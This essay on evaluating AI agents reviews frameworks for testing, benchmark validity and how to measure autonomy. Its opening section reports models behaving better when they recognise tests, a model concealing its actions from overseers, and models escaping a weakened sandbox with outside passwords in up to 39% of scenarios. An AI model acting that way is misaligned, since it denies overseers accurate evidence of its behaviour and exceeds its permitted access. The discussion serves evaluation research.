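Even a more realistic test won't predict a model's behavior in use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Whether the model is being tested is part of the context C in the formula, and it is the one part that testers cannot make the same as in the workplace.

Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, expressed suspicion more often than any of its other recent models that they were being evaluated. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this makes the models' behavior in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic expects the difficulty to grow as models improve, according to *Anthropic шокираше*, a report by the Macedonian news outlet Denar. The report also cites the Mythos 5.2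 system card, Anthropic's account of the model's testing. The card describes the model as better than its predecessors at concealing its actions in several tests, especially when overseers could not see its reasoning, though its overall performance on new tests of covert action was low.

An earlier model provides some evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. In September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested in about 13% of cases and generally behaved unusually well afterwards, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns of internal activity they associated with fake or suspicious material, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement.

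The effect on a score depends on how often the agent recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent cuts corners on 4% of real jobs but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 13% of its tests, the testers will measure about 3.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 90%, they will measure 0.4%. Counting how often an agent says it is being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises tests, since it may recognise one without saying so.

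An improvement in test results is hard to interpret when a model may have recognised the test. Anthropic recently placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the exercise more often. Another model, Opus 5.5, expressed suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but had almost the same escape rate, 3.3%. This favours the first explanation but does not settle the question, because Opus 5.5 may have had suspicions it did not express.

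Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testers and research on the models' internal workings. Records of ordinary use avoid the problem of staged scenarios, but they contain few rare and dangerous situations, which are the main reason for staging scenarios.

### The case for holding the context fixed

People who run technical tests can reply that comparing agents requires a fixed context. If two purchasing agents work in different companies and one makes fewer mistakes, the cause could be the agent, the catalogue, the staff or the kind of orders. If both receive the same requests in the same copy of the ordering system, the difference comes from the agents. The test is also easy to repeat, and other laboratories can check it.

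Vishwarupe and colleagues accept much of this. They want to keep benchmarks, and propose that testers either compare models while holding the scaffold fixed or vary the scaffold while holding the model fixed. They also consider the objection that companies already measure their products in use through clicks, repeat visits and completed tasks. They reply that these figures show whether a product meets the company's goals, but not whether users can check what it tells them.

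However, they go too far in describing evidence from a lower level as an upper bound on what a tester can claim at a higher one, because adding a scaffold and a workplace can also improve behavior. In their own experiment, the right instructions raised Claude's score on verification support from 0.42 to 2.00. The purchasing agent might likewise do better in a company whose staff write clear requests than it did in the test.

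Tests can also come much closer to real work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. When it appeared in October 2025, a panel of 40 judges found that the best agent, Manus, produced work that a reasonable client would accept in only 2.5% of cases (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Agents already looked impressive on other benchmarks in 2025, but on this one they scored low at first and then improved rapidly.

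OpenAI's GDPval is a similar test, with tasks from 44 occupations. Expert graders compared the work of models and professionals without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the share of these comparisons won by OpenAI's models rose from roughly 10% to 35% in a year. The models in the 2025 study did best when the task supplied all the context, and less well in occupations where people build relationships over time or work out what a client really wants.

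These results show that tests outside the workplace can be informative about an agent's ability to do real work, but they do not refute the argument from B = f(M, S, C). The Remote Labor Index is informative because it resembles actual use more closely, testing whole agents on real projects with human judges. It still tests them in only one context, in which a panel judges the finished work and no client depends on the result.

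Whether a score of 41.3% is good enough can depend on how long the client spends checking the agent's work. Suppose a freelancer needs ten hours for a project, and the client checks everything the agent produces and gives the failures to the freelancer. If checking takes c hours per project, people spend an average of c + 0.587 × 10 hours on each one, so the agent saves time only if c is below 4.13. At the October 2025 score of 2.5%, the limit would have been 15 minutes. The index measures the agents' progress, but the client also needs to know how long checking takes and how many bad results it misses, both of which depend on people.

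Reports from users give some reason to doubt that high benchmark scores predict good performance in use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi found mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra despite its high benchmark scores, and complained that it often misjudges what the user wants. One organisation's tasks and one blogger's impressions cannot show that benchmarks rank models wrongly, since the best available model can still fall short. Settling that would take field studies that compare test scores with results at work.

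In the meantime, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that developers publish a short profile with each claim. It would state the level of the claim, the evidence about the model and about interaction, the scaffold, the deployment context, and the configurations the result applies to. For the purchasing agent, a developer could report 98% correct orders with a particular model, set of instructions and $5,000 limit, on a stated mix of requests in a copy of the ordering system. If the developer had not tested whether staff can spot the wrong orders, it would have to write "not measured" under interaction. The profile would not stop anyone from advertising the 98% alone, as Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge, but a buyer could see which questions remained open.

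## Frameworks that add people, time and institutions to the evaluation

Testers have to decide what to record about the people who work with an agent before a developer can enter anything except "not measured" under interaction. Three frameworks published between 2023 and 2026 suggest what to record. Each team also surveyed existing research to show that evaluators were neglecting what it wanted to add.

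### Three layers of context

Weidinger and colleagues proposed the first framework in 2023. They examine a risk at three layers, each taking in more of the system's surroundings. The capability layer covers the AI system itself, including its outputs and training data. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

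Their main example is misinformation. At the capability layer, a tester measures how often a system produces false statements. Whether people believe those statements depends on who reads them and whether the product labels AI-made content, so the tester needs an experiment with people. Whether the statements damage public knowledge also depends on wider conditions, such as whether a country has trusted fact-checkers. The tester therefore defines a measure of the same risk at each layer and ends with three sets of results.

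The methods also differ by layer. Benchmarks and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) suit the capability layer. Behavioural experiments and user research suit the human interaction layer, and pilot releases, impact assessments and forecasts suit the systemic impact layer. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. The human interaction layer always needs human participants. Weidinger and colleagues considered replacing them with AI simulations but judged the method too immature to support decisions about real systems.

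They make AI developers mainly responsible for evaluating capability, companies that build products on the models for human interaction, and governments and other outside bodies for systemic impact. This division suits agents less well. The company that uses the purchasing agent sets its spending limit and employs the clerk who checks its orders, so it holds much of the evidence about human interaction, but it has no clear place in the scheme.

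*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports on a Google DeepMind team's collection of every safety evaluation it knew of, up to 10 October 2023, that had been applied to a generative AI system. The team sorted the evaluations into three layers, with 85.6% testing capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to mid-December 2023, labelled more than 200 evaluations, and again found few that involved users or wider society. Largely the same team did both surveys and used the same three layers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

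*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites a separate count, in which studies with human data made up about 9% of papers at AAAI and NeurIPS, two large AI conferences, from 2021 to 2023. The paper presents this figure as a sign that human participation is growing. The figure covers AI research in general, so its closeness to 9.1% is probably a coincidence.

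The number of evaluations is also a poor guide to how much evaluators know. They may learn more from one careful field study than from several benchmarks, and many tests can cover the same small part of a risk. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping and offensive content, but 17% of them examined how men and women are associated with particular jobs. Several tests of discrimination covered only gender or skin colour, not traits such as age, religion or disability.

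Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to integrate the results from all three layers but give no rule for doing so. They warn that combining several tests into one result can hide a fault in one of them. They regard "safe enough" as a value judgement, which should come from a legitimate process such as an expert group or a democratic institution. If the purchasing agent did well at the capability layer and badly at the human interaction layer, the company would know what was wrong with the agent but would still have to decide for itself whether to use it.

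### Four axes and a single score

In June 2025 another team proposed an evaluation model specifically for agents, with four axes and a formula for combining the results. The technical axis covers task success, speed and use of resources. The human-centred axis covers how hard the agent is to use, how well it and its users hand work to each other, and whether users trust it to the right degree. The temporal axis covers whether performance lasts as conditions change. The contextual axis covers legal compliance, financial and reputational risk, economic return and how well the agent fits existing work.

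A tester converts the results on each axis into a score between 0 and 1 and calculates

U = w_T T + w_H H + w_R R + w_C C,

where T, H, R and C are the technical, human-centred, temporal and contextual scores, and the four weights add up to 1. The team thinks that current practice in effect sets w_T close to 1. For high-stakes uses it suggests weights such as 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25.

Its example is a system that scores 0.9 on the technical axis but only 0.2 on each of the human-centred and temporal axes, for a total of 0.55. The team does not report the contextual score, but it must be 0.76, because the other three contribute 0.36 to the total. Even a perfect contextual score would have raised the total only to 0.61. In this case the formula marks down a system that looks excellent on a benchmark, as the team intends.

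But a weighted sum also lets strength on one axis make up for failure on another. Suppose the purchasing agent scored 1 on three axes and 0 on the human-centred one because nobody could understand its reports well enough to check them. Its total would be 0.75. The team recognises that the axes affect one another and says advanced versions should account for this, but gives no formula. A company could avoid the problem by setting a minimum score for each axis.

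The choice of weights can also decide which agent wins. Suppose agent A scores 0.98 on the technical axis and 0.4 on the human-centred axis, agent B scores 0.8 and 0.6, and both score 0.7 on the other two. With the suggested weights, A wins narrowly, by 0.709 to 0.705. If the company swaps the technical and human-centred weights, B wins by 0.695 to 0.680. The team says that weights should reflect the field and its tolerance for risk, and that the formula makes trade-offs clear. That is reasonable if the company fixes the weights before testing. A vendor who chooses them afterwards can pick the winner, so a buyer should also ask for the four separate scores.

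The team defends human-centred measures against the possible objection that they are too subjective. It argues that users' impressions affect whether they adopt a system, and that standard questionnaires make those impressions comparable. It cites TrAAIT, which measures clinicians' trust in AI, and NASA-TLX, which measures mental workload, and says that scores on such instruments correlate strongly with how deployments turn out. This argument is convincing about adoption but less so about safety, since a clerk may like and trust an agent and still miss its wrong orders. A better reply is that some human-centred measures don't rely on opinion, such as a count of the errors the clerk catches.

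The team also anticipates the objection that a framework for every field will be too vague for any of them. It proposes a small core with one measure per axis, to which each sector adds its own, and compares this with safety standards in aerospace and pharmaceuticals. But it describes the core so loosely that two hospitals could both report an agent's "workflow fit" and measure different things. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws lessons from the same industries, including that evaluators have to keep refining their metrics and that evaluation needs established institutions and norms. The four-axis team asks policymakers to standardise human-centred measures, but until somebody does, the core mostly names what to measure without specifying how.

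### Problems with the evidence for the four axes

The team justified the model by reviewing papers on agent evaluation published between January 2023 and April 2025. Two reviewers screened 138 papers and kept 84. Of these, 83% used technical measures, 53% safety measures, 30% human-centred measures and 30% economic ones. Only 15% combined technical and human-centred measures, and 5% followed a system over time.

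Some of these figures cannot be right. The team also gives separate shares for academic and industry papers:

| Type of measure | All papers | Academic papers | Industry papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 83% | 96% | 87% |
| Human-centred | 30% | 34% | 57% |
| Economic | 30% | 14% | 39% |

If these two groups make up the whole sample, each overall share must lie between the academic and industry shares. The overall economic share does, but the overall technical and human-centred shares are lower than both.

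The inconsistency also affects the figure that best supports the team's argument, that 15% of papers used both technical and human-centred measures. If 96% of academic papers used technical measures and 34% used human-centred ones, at least 30% must have used both, because the two shares add up to 130%. By the same reasoning, at least 44% of industry papers must have used both. The overall share would then be at least 30%, twice what the team reports.

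The review may have calculated some percentages from the 138 papers it screened and others from the 84 it kept, but it does not explain the difference. Technical measures are more common than human-centred ones in every column, so that general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

The team also counted a paper as human-centred even if a language model stood in for the user, so the share of papers in which people took part may be below 30%. The review's categories do not quite match the model's four axes. For example, a measure of how well an agent fits into existing work counts as human-centred in the review but contextual in the model.

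The team adds examples of failed deployments in health care, finance and retail, but several of these systems were chatbots rather than agents. Users manipulated the delivery company DPD's chatbot into swearing. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong fare information from its chatbot. McDonald's drive-through system was closer to an agent because it took orders, and it once added 260 Chicken McNuggets to one. These cases show that AI systems can fail embarrassingly in use, but not how often that happens or that better scores on the other three axes would have predicted it.

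### Difficulty that comes from the organisation

The third framework treats the workplace as a source of difficulty for the agent. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical difficulty from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is for someone who already has the objective, the inputs and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty arises when a person or agent has to find these things, reconcile them or get them from others.

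For example, after a merger, a human resources employee may have to determine the service date for a group of staff. The calculation might be trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of the sources may disagree, some of the information may be confidential, and because there is a deadline, it matters whom the employee asks first. By contrast, an engineering problem with a complete specification may be very hard, but the engineer can solve it alone.

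Barres and colleagues describe organisational conditions along six dimensions from organisation theory. Task interdependence is how far the task depends on other people's work. Information structure covers who holds the relevant knowledge and whether the sources agree, and authority structure covers who may decide, approve or overrule. Temporal structure covers deadlines, waiting and the order of steps. Incentive structure is about whether the people involved want the same thing, and environmental dynamism is about whether conditions change during the task.

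These frameworks connect these conditions to what an agent has to do and how a tester can check it. For example, if only the workshop knows how many filters it needs, the purchasing agent has to ask. The company can provide a chat channel for this, and the tester can check whether the agent found out the number before ordering. The tester should also check the agent's conduct, because an agent can place the right order and still skip a required approval.

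Unlike the four-axis team, Barres and colleagues do not add their dimensions together. A task that involves many people can be easy if they work independently, so a total would not show what makes a task hard. They suggest keeping the technical task roughly constant and varying the organisational conditions. A tester could give the purchasing agent 300 orders with every quantity and spending limit in its instructions, then repeat the orders when only the workshop knows the quantities and only the manager knows the limits. The drop in the agent's score would measure how much the organisational conditions affect its performance.

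τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents that Barres also led, already does something similar. The agent either does everything itself or has to guide a user through some of the steps. Having to guide the user reduced the success rate by 18% for GPT-4.1 and by 25% for o4-mini. Both models are old, so the drop may be smaller for current agents.

### What the prominent benchmarks include

Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks to see how common such tests are. They drew the benchmarks from two public indices, papers that major conferences had singled out, and the results that leading AI companies publish with their models. The papers for 312 benchmarks (60%) mentioned at least one of the six dimensions, but only 118 (23%) claimed to include one in the benchmark. Only 81 benchmarks (16%) measured performance on a dimension separately. Without a separate measure, when an agent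 fails, a tester cannot tell whether it skipped an approval or ordered the wrong part.

Even these benchmarks cover a narrow range of situations. Of the 27 that include authority, 11 use a written policy that the agent must follow. Only four benchmarks include knowledge held by colleagues. Barres and colleagues mention a purchase that needs a manager's approval because it exceeds a spending limit, almost exactly the purchasing agent's situation. The closest case they found among the 522 was in OSWorld 2.0, where a simulated manager posts purchasing limits and exceptions.

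Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index claims to cover any of the six dimensions. In both, the agent works alone and receives all its materials at the start, so a high score on either is weak evidence of how the agent would manage the merger task.

Coverage is improving. Developers claimed an organisational dimension for one of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023 and for 42 of the 129 from January to October 2026, although part of the rise reflects which benchmarks the indices track. Barres and colleagues also looked at 523 conference benchmarks that seemed likely to have organisational content or were based on games. Developers claimed at least one such dimension for 77% of these, so researchers are evidently building such tests, but few become prominent.

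The count has weaknesses. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, coded the benchmarks from their papers rather than their tasks, so it would have missed features that a paper doesn't describe. When the team repeated the coding for 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94% of the labels for claimed dimensions. If those 40 resembled the full 522, much of this agreement could be due to chance. Only 7.5% of the possible claims among the 522 were positive, so two runs that assigned labels at random at that rate would agree 86% of the time. The runs could also agree because the model made the same mistake in both.

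Barres and Barton work at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made training data and evaluations, and the other two authors are at Copenhagen Business School. Mercor could benefit commercially if developers decided they needed new kinds of benchmark. But every positive label comes with a quotation from the paper being labelled, which makes the result easier to check than most.

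A more basic limitation is that a benchmark could include all six dimensions without involving any people. Developers often use language models to play the coworkers and customers, and Barres and colleagues say it is still an open question whether these models are valid substitutes for real people. Their framework can test whether an agent asks a manager at the right time, but it can't show what a real manager would do next.

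### User studies and field studies

Counting benchmarks leaves out research that uses other methods. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) classified 112 papers on AI agents for purposes such as disaster response, public health and social policy. Only 14% were user studies (11 papers) or field studies (five). There were also 36 conceptual studies, 30 simulations and 12 offline benchmarks, and the rest were literature reviews or used a mixture of methods.

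Two language models labelled the papers from their titles and abstracts, and one of the researchers labelled 50 of them by hand. A paper whose abstract did not mention its user study could easily have been put in another category. The sample also goes back to 2015 and includes older kinds of agent. But the older papers do not seem to explain the lack of practical testing, since 25% of papers from 2023 onward reported any real-world use or small-scale test, compared with 28% of earlier papers.

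Most of the papers also left out where the agent would work. None of the 47 papers on institutions and social policy named a particular country, city or population in its title or abstract. An agent that helps allocate housing, for instance, would have to follow different laws in Texas and Denmark, and a tester who does not know which laws apply cannot say whether its decisions are correct.

The surveys all found that evaluators pay less attention to people than to system performance. So did the audit by Vishwarupe and colleagues, in which no benchmark measured whether users could check an answer. The percentages should not be averaged, because one survey counted safety evaluations, another counted benchmarks and two counted papers. The teams were also all arguing for broader evaluation, and they chose categories that suited that argument. Different categories would probably change the size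 of the gap, but five field studies in 112 papers would likely still be a small number.

### The frameworks applied to the purchasing agent

The table shows where each framework would place eight questions that the company might ask about its purchasing agent.

| Question | Three layers | Four axes | Organisational difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are its orders correct when requests are complete? | Capability | Technical | Technical difficulty |
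| Does it ask the workshop when a quantity is missing? | Human interaction | Human-centred | Information structure |
| Does it seek approval for an $8,000 need instead of splitting the order? | Capability | Contextual | Authority structure |
| Does it resist a supplier who wants it to buy too much? | Capability | Technical | Incentive structure |
| Does the clerk notice its wrong orders? | Human interaction | Human-centred | Not covered |
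| Are its orders still correct six months later? | Capability, tested again after launch | Temporal | Not covered, except for changes during a task |
| How much do its mistakes cost the company? | Systemic impact | Contextual | Performance outcomes |
| Do small suppliers lose business? | Systemic impact | Not clearly covered | Not covered |

Some of these placements are debatable. For example, splitting an order could count as a technical failure if the developer had put the rule in the agent's instructions. "Temporal" also has two meanings. In the four-axis framework, it refers to changes in performance over months, whereas Barres and colleagues use it for deadlines and waiting within a task.

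Barres and colleagues' framework would help a benchmark developer most, because its dimensions can be turned into tasks. For the company, the clerk may matter more, because the cost of the agent's mistakes depends on how many the clerk catches. Only the two older frameworks cover this, and only Weidinger and colleagues' clearly includes the suppliers, who have no say in whether the company uses the agent.

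Answering all eight questions would cost far more than the technical test alone. The four-axis team responds to the objection that extra measures slow development by saying that a company can start with the core measures and add others later, and that finding a problem early saves time. The team gives no figures for the cost or the saving. Its reply is still reasonable for some of the questions. The company already keeps invoices and records of returned goods, so it could fairly cheaply estimate the cost of the mistakes it knows about.

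The reply does not help with measures that take a long time. The agent's developer may replace the underlying model before a six-month study of the agent's accuracy ends. Weidinger and colleagues connect this with Collingridge's dilemma, the observation that early evaluation has more influence over a technology but later evaluation is more accurate. They recommend evaluating at several points. The company could run the technical test before launch, let the agent place one workshop's orders for a month, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. But if that workshop placed 100 orders, the company could expect only about two mistakes, too few to show whether the clerk would usually catch them.

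## Turning a disputed idea such as autonomy into a measurement

A company that adopts one of these frameworks still has to define terms such as "workflow fit" and "autonomy" before it can measure them, and the definitions it chooses can reverse the result.

One hypothetical agent checks 1,000 prices a month and copies them into a spreadsheet. It makes 950 of the checks without approval and asks a clerk about the other 50, because those suppliers' websites require a login. A second hypothetical agent chooses suppliers for 100 purchases a month. It places 60 of the orders without approval, at an average of $2,000 each, and sends the other 40 to a manager.

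One definition of autonomy is the share of its actions that an agent takes without approval. By this definition, the price-checking agent is more autonomous than the supplier-choosing agent, because it takes 95% of its actions without approval, compared with 60%. The supplier-choosing agent is more autonomous if autonomy is instead defined as the range of decisions an agent may make, because it commits the company's money, while the price-checking agent makes no important decisions.

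Researchers' definitions differ in a similar way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. It treats agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, as a separate property that a lack of tools can limit. In the paper's example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. The approval-free share is close to what the paper calls autonomy, and the decision range is closer to what it calls agency.

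*Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses Mirsky's six-level scale, on which an agent reaches level 3 only if it can recognise that a task is beyond it and hand control to a person. If the supplier-choosing agent learned to do this, it would move up the scale, but its approval-free share would fall because it would refer more purchases to the manager. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats setting one's own goals as part of autonomy, and neither invented agent sets its own goals.

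Even the labels can mislead, because different scales can use the same word differently. Lassiter and Bent describe a scale on which a "consultant" is an AI with level 2 autonomy, while on Feng and colleagues' scale a "consultant" is the user of an agent with level 3 autonomy.

### From a word to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that people who evaluate generative AI should treat disputed terms the way social scientists treat "democracy" or "ideology". They adapt a four-level scheme from a political science paper, Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001).

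The background concept is everything that people mean by a word. A team narrows it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that connects the word to things somebody can observe. The team then builds measurement instruments, such as scoring rules, guidelines for human raters or software that counts events in a log. It uses the instruments to obtain measurements. For the two agents, the levels might look like this:

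| Level | Approval-free share | Decision range |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by an agent's autonomy | Everything people mean by an agent's autonomy |
| Systematised concept | Actions without approval, divided by all actions | How many of ten purchasing decisions the agent may settle alone |
| Instruments | A program that counts approvals in the agent's log | A checklist that a reviewer compares with the agent's permissions and instructions |
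| Measurements | Price-checking 95%, supplier-choosing 60% | Price-checking 1 of 10, supplier-choosing 5 of 10 |

Four processes link the levels. Systematisation turns the background concept into a definition. It includes choosing which variables to record, called indicators, and deciding how to combine them. Operationalisation turns the definition into instruments, and application uses the instruments on data. During interrogation, the team checks whether the instruments and measurements are valid, and revises the instruments or the definition if they are not.

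Systematisation can change the result even after a team has chosen the approval-free share, because the team must still decide what counts as an action. The table counts each price check or purchase as one action. Suppose each purchase takes nine look-ups, which never need approval, and one order. The supplier-choosing agent's 100 purchases then take 1,000 tool calls, of which 40 need approval. If the team counts tool calls, this agent scores 96%, higher than the price-checking agent, which makes one call per check and stays at 95%.

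A team that goes straight from the word "autonomy" to a program that counts log entries could make this choice without noticing. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often skip systematisation in this way. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping, defined stereotypes only broadly, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a social group counted.

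A written definition also lets more people take part. A purchasing manager can discuss whether look-ups should count as actions, but would struggle to find that choice in a program's code.

During application, the company must decide which data to use. It should take a random sample of ordinary purchases if it wants to know how many approvals to expect, and include suppliers who try to trick the agent if it wants to find weaknesses. Before launch, there are no purchases to sample. Replaying requests that staff sent to an older agent would not fully solve this, because people's requests depend on how the system has already responded. Wallach and colleagues mention simulated users as an alternative, if the team can first validate them.

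For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The papers for 78% of the benchmarks defined what they set out to measure, but 48% of those definitions concerned disputed concepts, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. About 53% came with evidence that they measured the intended concept, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are imprecise because, when two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a form of kappa.

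### Seven checks on a measurement

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Nobody can look up an agent's true autonomy and compare it with the score, so testers need indirect evidence. Wallach and colleagues list seven "lenses", or kinds of evidence.

A measurement has face validity if its definition, instruments and results look reasonable. A manager might object, for example, to calling the price-checking agent more autonomous than one that spends $120,000 a month on its own. Such judgements are subjective, so a team needs other evidence as well.

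Content validity is whether the definition covers the most important parts of the concept and the instruments match the definition. It has three parts. Contestedness is whether people dispute the concept, as they do with autonomy. Substantive validity is whether the team observes the right things, and only those. The approval-free share is weak here if autonomy depends partly on how important the agent's decisions are. Structural validity is whether the team combines its indicators correctly. A simple count is a poor way to measure the decision range because it gives the choice of a delivery date the same weight as the choice of a supplier.

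Convergent validity is whether the results agree with those of an established measure of the same or a similar concept. The company could compare the program's count of approvals with the count in its purchasing records. If the program counts 40 and the records contain 70, the program may be missing approvals that the manager gave by chat.

A measure has discriminant validity if its results differ from those of measures of distinct concepts. Feng and colleagues propose a test of autonomy that may lack it. They argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. In their "assisted evaluation", an agent first attempts some tasks alone, and a standby user then gives more help in each round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The less help it needs, the higher its autonomy level. An agent that never consults anyone but often fails would get a low level, although it fits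 their definition of high autonomy. The test therefore seems to measure capability as well.

A measurement has predictive validity if its results forecast something related to the concept but outside its definition. Suppose 2% of each agent's unapproved actions are wrong. The company can then expect 19 wrong prices a month from one agent and about one wrong order from the other. The approval-free share and the volume of work together predict how many mistakes reach the company's records without review. The decision range is a better guide to how much a mistake could cost.

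Hypothesis validity is whether the results confirm something already known about the concept. If the company knew from experience that managers spend less time per task on more autonomous agents, it could check whether they spend less time on the agents with higher scores.

Consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring, including unintended ones. If a regulator imposed strict rules on every agent with an approval-free share above 90%, the rules would cover the price-checking agent but not the one that spends money. If the regulator counted tool calls instead, a developer could lower its agent's score by making it ask for approval of harmless look-ups, which would waste the manager's time without improving safety.

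The company can use the approval-free share to plan staff time, since the two agents will send people 90 requests a month. It can use the decision range to decide which permissions to give an agent and where to set limits. Neither measure shows how much freedom users give agents in everyday work, or whether the manager would notice a bad order before approving it.

Researchers have begun to use some of these lenses to judge published studies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric for rating a study's validity as reasonable, a reason for caution or insufficient. A study can get the best rating for construct validity only if it distinguishes the behavior it is measuring from similar behavior, such as strategic deception from sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear).

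### From people's concerns to things to measure

A team can use the seven lenses to check a measure, but not to decide which concepts matter in a particular workplace. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a process for identifying those concepts before anyone chooses a test.

The team first gathers information about the people involved, the workflow, the constraints and the applicable rules. It can use interviews, workshops, surveys and documents. Holmes and colleagues let a language model summarise policies and suggest topics, but they think a team usually has to talk to staff to learn about informal workarounds and time pressure.

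The team then groups people's concerns into constructs, which are named and defined things to measure. It also describes the linking mechanism, which is Holmes and colleagues' term for how the system's behavior could lead to the outcomes people care about. The resulting Context Brief records who is involved, where they make decisions and what remains uncertain, and matches each concern to a construct and possible indicators.

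Their example is a hypothetical rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants to use AI to rank job applicants. Someone worries that staff will depend on the tool too much and lose important skills. The team names this construct "over-reliance". One linking mechanism is that busy recruiters may accept the top-ranked applicants by default. The team could record how often recruiters override the ranking, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application itself. It would have to observe recruiters at work, because testing the software alone would not show how they use it when they are busy.

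The same process could make the argument about autonomy unnecessary for the two invented agents. A clerk who wants to know how many approval requests to expect needs the approval-free share. A finance director who wants to know what an agent can commit the company to before anyone sees the decision needs the decision range and the spending limit. The team could call these constructs "approval workload" and "spending authority" and measure both without settling which one is really autonomy.

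Holmes and colleagues have yet to show that context specification leads to better decisions in a real organisation. They acknowledge that it depends on good internal documents and on skills that many organisations lack. Some of their constructs also need more systematisation. They use "productivity" for the question of whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and "fairness and equity" for the question of who benefits and who takes on new risks. Both terms are at least as broad as autonomy, so an evaluator who receives the brief still has to define them.

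### Who decides what is measured

The results of context specification depend on whom the organisation invites. A small supplier that loses business because the supplier-choosing agent keeps selecting its competitors will appear in the brief only if somebody thinks to include it. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that there is a similar problem across AI research, where benchmarks reflect the power of the people who choose them.

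Their argument starts from the observation that a few well-funded institutions create most of the influential benchmarks. Laboratories that score well on these benchmarks gain publicity, trust and investment. Other researchers then have to compete on the same benchmarks to get attention, although they had little say in choosing them. Large companies can best afford the computing power needed to compete, so they get much of the benefit and gain more influence over what the field counts as progress.

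Branford and Kraft connect this to four forms of oppression described by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In exploitation, many people's work mainly benefits a powerful few. In marginalisation, a system excludes people, such as researchers working on less widely used languages, whose results rarely count on prominent leaderboards. Powerlessness affects skilled researchers who take part but cannot change the criteria, and users who have to take the scores on trust. In cultural imperialism, one group's standards are treated as neutral. All of this can happen without anyone intending it, but Branford and Kraft call the injustice avoidable because the most powerful laboratories could change the system and have not.

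In one analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several contained too many questions about men or about Western places. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark created by Epoch AI, and the two kept their partnership secret until OpenAI released o3, a model it promoted with its FrontierMath results. These cases show that a benchmark can reflect its makers' outlook and that its funding can create a conflict of interest, but they don't show how much benchmarks have changed what researchers study.

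Branford and Kraft also go too far when they call many benchmarks "largely useless" for lack of evidence that they are valid. A benchmark may measure its concept well even if nobody has published evidence that it does. Their suspicion that companies oversell benchmark results for economic and political reasons is plausible, but overselling alone cannot easily explain the rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, where human judges assess the work.

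The choice of a measure can serve someone's interests even when every figure is accurate. The developer of the supplier-choosing agent could advertise the wide range of decisions it can make to customers, but tell a regulator worried about autonomous agents that it acts without approval 60% of the time. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the definition of autonomy.

As a remedy, Branford and Kraft want a wider range of people to debate and audit evaluations, and they want regulators to require repeated tests for particular uses. They warn that inviting people to participate does not necessarily give them power. Companies can use the votes on Chatbot Arena, for example, to improve their products without giving the voters a say in what the site measures.

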